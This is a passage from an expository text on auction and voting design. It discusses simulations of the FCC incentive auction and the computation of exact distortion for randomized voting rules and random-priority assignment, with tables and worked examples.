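
These studies measured the value of the stations that went off the air. Comparing the value of those that stayed on would make almost any auction look good. Suppose all the stations together are worth $10 billion, the best plan takes $1 billion worth off the air, and the auction takes $1.05 billion worth. The loss is 5% larger than necessary, but the value that remains is only 0.6% below the maximum.

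Nobody could make the same comparison for the whole country, because several days of computing weren't enough to find the best set of stations. In *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2023) instead compared versions of the clock auction, using 1,813 eligible US stations and two models of their values. The first model takes the higher of a station's value as a business and the value of its license and tower. The second uses bids the FCC released two years after the auction. A station's value was probably below any offer it accepted and above the offer at which it left. Many of these bounds are loose, so the researchers fitted a distribution of value per viewer to them.

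| Change to the auction | Value lost, business model | Value lost, bid model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the same spectrum in four stages instead of one | 26% more | 14% more |
| Leave the lower-frequency VHF channels out of the auction | 5% more | 12% more |
| Give every station the same score | about 25% more | 6% less |

In the last row, the FCC's scoring appears to help under one model of the unobserved values and to do slight harm under the other. The FCC used a custom program to check whether a station fits. Under both models, replacing it with the best standard program increased the value lost, by 22% to 45%.

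The first row suggests that the loss in the real auction was higher than the 4.8% found around New York in single-stage simulations. The FCC first tried to clear too much spectrum. Stations would have received $86 billion in the first stage, but carriers offered only $23 billion, so the FCC needed three more stages with smaller targets. Stations that had already left the auction stayed on the air even if the new target made a different choice better.

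The simulations also assume truthful bidding. This assumption is reasonable for an owner with one station whose only choice is between staying on the air and selling. It is less certain to hold for owners with several stations, who could gain by keeping some out of the auction, and for stations that could also accept a smaller payment to move to a VHF channel.

### The best lottery for a given set of ballots

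Ballots contain only rankings, so a bound for an election has to hold for every set of utilities consistent with them. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast way to find the lottery over candidates with the lowest distortion on the ballots cast. The paper assumes that each voter's utilities sum to one and that voters rank candidates correctly, without the random errors that improve the guarantees of some voting rules.

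Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer A and the other 40 prefer B. If A wins outright, the ratio could be as high as 2.33, because A's supporters may be almost indifferent while B's supporters care only about B, which gives total utilities of 30 for A and 70 for B. The best lottery for these ballots elects A 57% of the time and has a ratio of at most 1.48. If 80 voters prefer A, the best lottery elects A 73% of the time and has a ratio of at most 1.32. With two candidates, an even split is the worst case, and the best possible guarantee is then 1.5.

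With more candidates, the calculation has to cover infinitely many possible utilities. Ebadian and colleagues simplified it by asking whether some candidate's total utility could exceed d times the lottery's expected utility, for a given number d. The difference between these two quantities is a sum over voters, so each voter's worst case can be found separately. In that worst case, the voter always values their top k candidates equally and the rest at zero, for some k, so with m candidates there are only m possibilities to check per voter.

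The analyst must also find the best lottery and the smallest possible d together. This involves multiplying d by the candidates' probabilities, but treating each product as a single variable makes the problem a linear program.

Ebadian and colleagues tested the program on 7,742 sets of real rankings, and it took about nine seconds on average. They reported running times for these rankings but not distortions, so the test doesn't show how much better the guarantees are on real ballots than in the worst case.

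The best lottery depends on the ballots, so voters may have a reason to misreport their preferences. An organizer who wants a truthful rule can instead give candidates points for their position on each ballot and pick the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to the points. The guarantee then has to cover all possible ballots.

### Exact distortion with few candidates

Researchers usually compare these point-based rules by how their distortion grows with the number of candidates. By that standard, the best is the Golden Rule, with a distortion of order √(m ln m). Half of the time, it picks a candidate uniformly at random. Otherwise it uses the harmonic rule, which gives 1 point for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. (The points printed in Ebadian and colleagues' paper give less weight to the uniform choice, but their results match this version.)

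Ebadian and colleagues calculated the exact distortion of these rules for up to five candidates.

| Rule | 2 candidates | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic rule | 1.56 | 1.99 | 2.35 | 2.68 |
| Borda points, random winner | 1.52 | 2.00 | 2.56 | 3.15 |
| Golden Rule | 1.71 | 2.28 | 2.75 | 3.17 |
| Random dictator | 1.52 | 2.16 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Best rule of this type | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |

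With three to five candidates, the harmonic rule has a better guarantee than the Golden Rule, although its distortion grows faster as the number of candidates increases. For example, when all voters want the same one of three candidates and place no value on the others, the harmonic rule elects that candidate 55% of the time. The Golden Rule does so only 44% of the time because it often chooses at random without using the ballots. Random choice protects against bad cases when there are many candidates, but it does more harm than good when there are few.

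A committee choosing among five candidates should therefore prefer the harmonic rule, or better still the rule in the last row, whose points were chosen for five candidates. No randomized rule can guarantee a distortion below 2.30 for five candidates, so little room for improvement remains. Rules that always elect the candidate with the most points do much worse. The best one that Ebadian and colleagues found has a distortion of 11.4.

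The figures also show that a growth rate is a poor guide to distortion in small elections. With m candidates, random dictator's distortion is of order m^(3/2). For five candidates, that would be about 11 if the unknown constant were 1, but the exact figure is 4. An organizer can use the exact values before anyone votes, but computing them becomes too slow with many more candidates.

### Doing the same for random priority

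Ebadian and colleagues suggest that their techniques may extend to assignment problems, and the extension to random priority is short. An office with everyone's rankings can simulate many random orders to estimate F(k), each person's chance of getting one of their top k items. In the worst case, as in the proof of the √n bound, each person values their top few items at about 1 and the rest at about 0.

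To test whether the ratio can exceed some number d, the office gives each person a score for each item they might receive in the best assignment. If the item is k-th on that person's list, the score is the larger of

1 − d·F(k) and −d·F(1)

The first expression covers the case where the person values that item and everything ranked above it at 1, and the second covers the case where they value only their favorite. The last-ranked item always gets the second score because it is worth 0. A standard matching algorithm then finds the assignment with the highest total score. If that total is positive, the ratio can exceed d. The worst ratio consistent with the rankings is the d at which the highest total is zero.

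Suppose Ana ranks three items in the order b, a, c, while Ben and Cleo both rank them a, b, c. Under random priority, Ana gets her favorite with probability 2/3, and Ben and Cleo each get theirs with probability 1/2. The calculation gives a worst ratio of 1.2, compared with 1.5 when all three rankings are the same. Counting only first choices would give a weaker bound of 1.8. Setting d to 1 gives the largest possible total loss, which is 1/3 here, or about 0.11 per person.

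New York's supplementary round would suit this method because a computer can simulate random priority on the recorded lists as often as necessary. The result would be at most the existing bound of 1.65, as long as programs that students left off their lists are assigned a value of zero. The method requires honest lists but does not require a model of strategic bidding.

A low result would be informative, but a high one might not be. If 10,000 people submit the same ranking, the calculation gives the full worst-case ratio of about 71, even if they all have identical values and the actual ratio is 1. Bids narrow the range of possible values because bidders choose between money and something else. People who only rank options make no such choice, so the office would still have to ask them how strongly they feel.
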